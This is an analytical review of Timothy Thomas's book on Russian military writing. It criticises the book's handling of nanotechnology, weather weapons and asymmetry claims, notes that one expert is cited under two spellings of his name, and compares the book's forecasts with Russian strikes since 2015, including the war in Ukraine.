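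The "disorganization weapon" applies the same reasoning to whole institutions and societies. Colonels N. A. Sergeyev and D. A. Lovtsov wrote in 1999 that an enemy is easier to fight once disorganized or disoriented. They described combining propaganda with economic and psychological pressure to push an opponent into dead-end decisions, wasted spending or internal quarrels. An outsider might recommend an organizational structure that creates conflicts nobody can resolve. The idea overlaps with reflexive control, but it also aims to damage the opponent's ability to act together.

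The colonels worried that Russia could be a victim of such pressures, and proposed a simulation game to study them and work out defenses. Thomas expects Russians to examine whether the method could be used against American networks, which is plausible but is his own inference. He also reports that a Russian scientist frankly explained the method's appeal, saying that Russia lacked the industry to achieve information superiority and would try to disorganize its opponent instead.

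The term "asymmetry" covers too much in chapter 8. Thomas's examples include smoke, genetic weapons, and regaining Cuba as an ally. Mikhail Rastopshin, a Russian critic of the arms program, complained in 2007 that people used the term "asymmetric weapon" to hide the poor state of rearmament. His complaint applies to much of the material Thomas collected.

### Nanorobots, weather weapons and a man with two names

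In January 2009 *Red Star*, the military's main newspaper, published an article on nanotechnology by Ivan Chichikov. (The name may be a pseudonym, since Chichikov is the swindler in Gogol's *Dead Souls*.) He imagined a "nanoarmy" that would attack like a hive, robots small enough to enter a human body and kill, and machines that could find and disable nuclear weapons. Vladimir Shenk, an Israeli author writing in a Russian defense weekly, described weapons that would cause floods or clear the clouds over a target. Thomas also cites a boast by the nationalist politician Vladimir Zhirinovskiy that Russian scientists would alter the earth's gravitational field and put the United States under the oceans.

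Thomas's defense is that he reports what Russians write, and a book about Russian military writing should record what the army's own newspaper prints. But after the passage on weather and geophysical weapons, he says that it is "for the reader to decide" which claims are true, because nobody ever produced conclusive evidence. This makes the claims look equally unsettled to readers, most of whom know less about the subject than he does. Some of them don't need investigation, since no known technology can change the earth's gravity. Cloud seeding does exist, though its effects are modest, and a 1977 treaty that the Soviet Union joined bans large-scale hostile use of such techniques.

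Thomas is also less neutral about nanotechnology than this defense implies. He writes in his own voice that Russia's military "can be expected to develop" nano-weapons for controlling people's minds, and that the nanotechnological threat may give Russia an advantage in a future war. Journalists and politicians are also not the only sources of the outlandish material. Bogdanov and Gorbunov's article lists six sensible trends, but it also includes climatic measures and "psychotronic" weapons, supposed devices for influencing the mind.

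Two of the experts in the chapter are almost certainly one person. Thomas cites Georgiy Gennadievich Malenetsky, a historian and mathematician who told *Red Star* in June 2008 that scientists would create "bio-robots or zombies" in human or animal form. He also predicted hundreds of thousands of tiny satellites that could disable spacecraft, and miniature drones that would take pictures, eavesdrop and release poison. Several pages later, Professor Georgiy Malinetskiy of the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics predicts hundreds of thousands of tiny satellites and a "combat dragonfly" that can photograph, eavesdrop and poison. According to the endnotes, both sets of predictions come from articles by the same journalist, Yevgeniy Lisanov, published three months apart. The different spellings mean little, since the book also spells Vorobyov's name in more than one way. A reader who misses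 this will think that two specialists reached the same conclusions.

Malinetskiy gave a much more sober account in *Nanotechnologies*, an undated speech to members of the Russian parliament. He said the field was still at the "alchemy" stage and its core problems were not yet understood. Basic research had not received a single ruble, and attempts to start courses at two leading Moscow universities had failed. He still regarded biorobots as a serious threat and wanted international talks to prevent an arms race. He also had an interest in the matter, because his institute was taking part in the national nanotechnology program and he was asking parliament to make more use of it. The establishment took him seriously. In a 2023 conference paper, he described himself as a member of a scientific council of the government's Military-Industrial Commission.

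Thomas's warnings about the program held up better than his predictions. The state nanotechnology corporation, founded in 2007, became Rusnano in 2011 and invested in businesses such as solar panels. In November 2021 it had trouble with its debts, and the Moscow exchange suspended trading in its bonds. In chapter 13 Thomas relayed military specialists' view that nanotechnology would matter as much in ten years as information technology did in 2011. No nanorobot weapon has entered Russian service. By 2015 Thomas's attention had moved elsewhere. The contents list of the Foreign Military Studies Office's later book has sections on drones and electronic warfare but none on nanotechnology.

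### Russian strikes since 2015

Russia had acquired the range by October 2015, when its ships in the Caspian Sea fired cruise missiles at targets in Syria about 1,500 kilometers away. The attack on Ukraine in February 2022 was a harder test, and it began roughly in the order that the three officers had described. About an hour before the invasion, Russian hackers disabled modems on a commercial satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. Missiles then hit airfields, radars and command posts.

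Ukraine's leaders and commanders kept communicating, and the war was still undecided four years later, although Gareev, Bogdanov and Gorbunov had all expected the opening phase to be decisive. Makarov's forecast about mobilization also held up poorly, since Putin had to call up 300,000 reservists in September 2022. Gareev's other point looks much more accurate, because a war between two well-armed opponents was very different from the one-sided campaigns the theorists had learned from.

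The shorter links of the 2009 chain eventually worked. In July 2024 a Russian drone filmed Ukrainian fighter aircraft at the Myrhorod air base, more than 100 kilometers from Russian territory, while ballistic missiles struck them. Ukraine admitted losses but disputed the number. Near the front, small drones now do much of what a reconnaissance-fire complex does, because the operator who finds a target can fly the drone into it. Malinetskiy's dragonfly is the closest thing in the nanotechnology section to these drones, which are larger and carry explosives.

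At ranges beyond 500 kilometers, Russia has relied more on numbers than on speed. It launched more than 800 drones in a single night in September 2025. Most could do little more than fly to preset coordinates, so they could hit a power station but not a launcher that moves.

In 1995 Denisenko wanted missiles that could choose their own targets. Ukrainian military intelligence reported a more modest version in June 2025, a Russian attack drone called the V2U that could search for and select targets by itself using an American Nvidia processor. The three officers of 2009 also assumed that Russia would win superiority in space before its long-range strikes began. But in early 2026 some Russian units were still guiding attack drones through Starlink, an American company's satellite network, until the company blocked their terminals that February.
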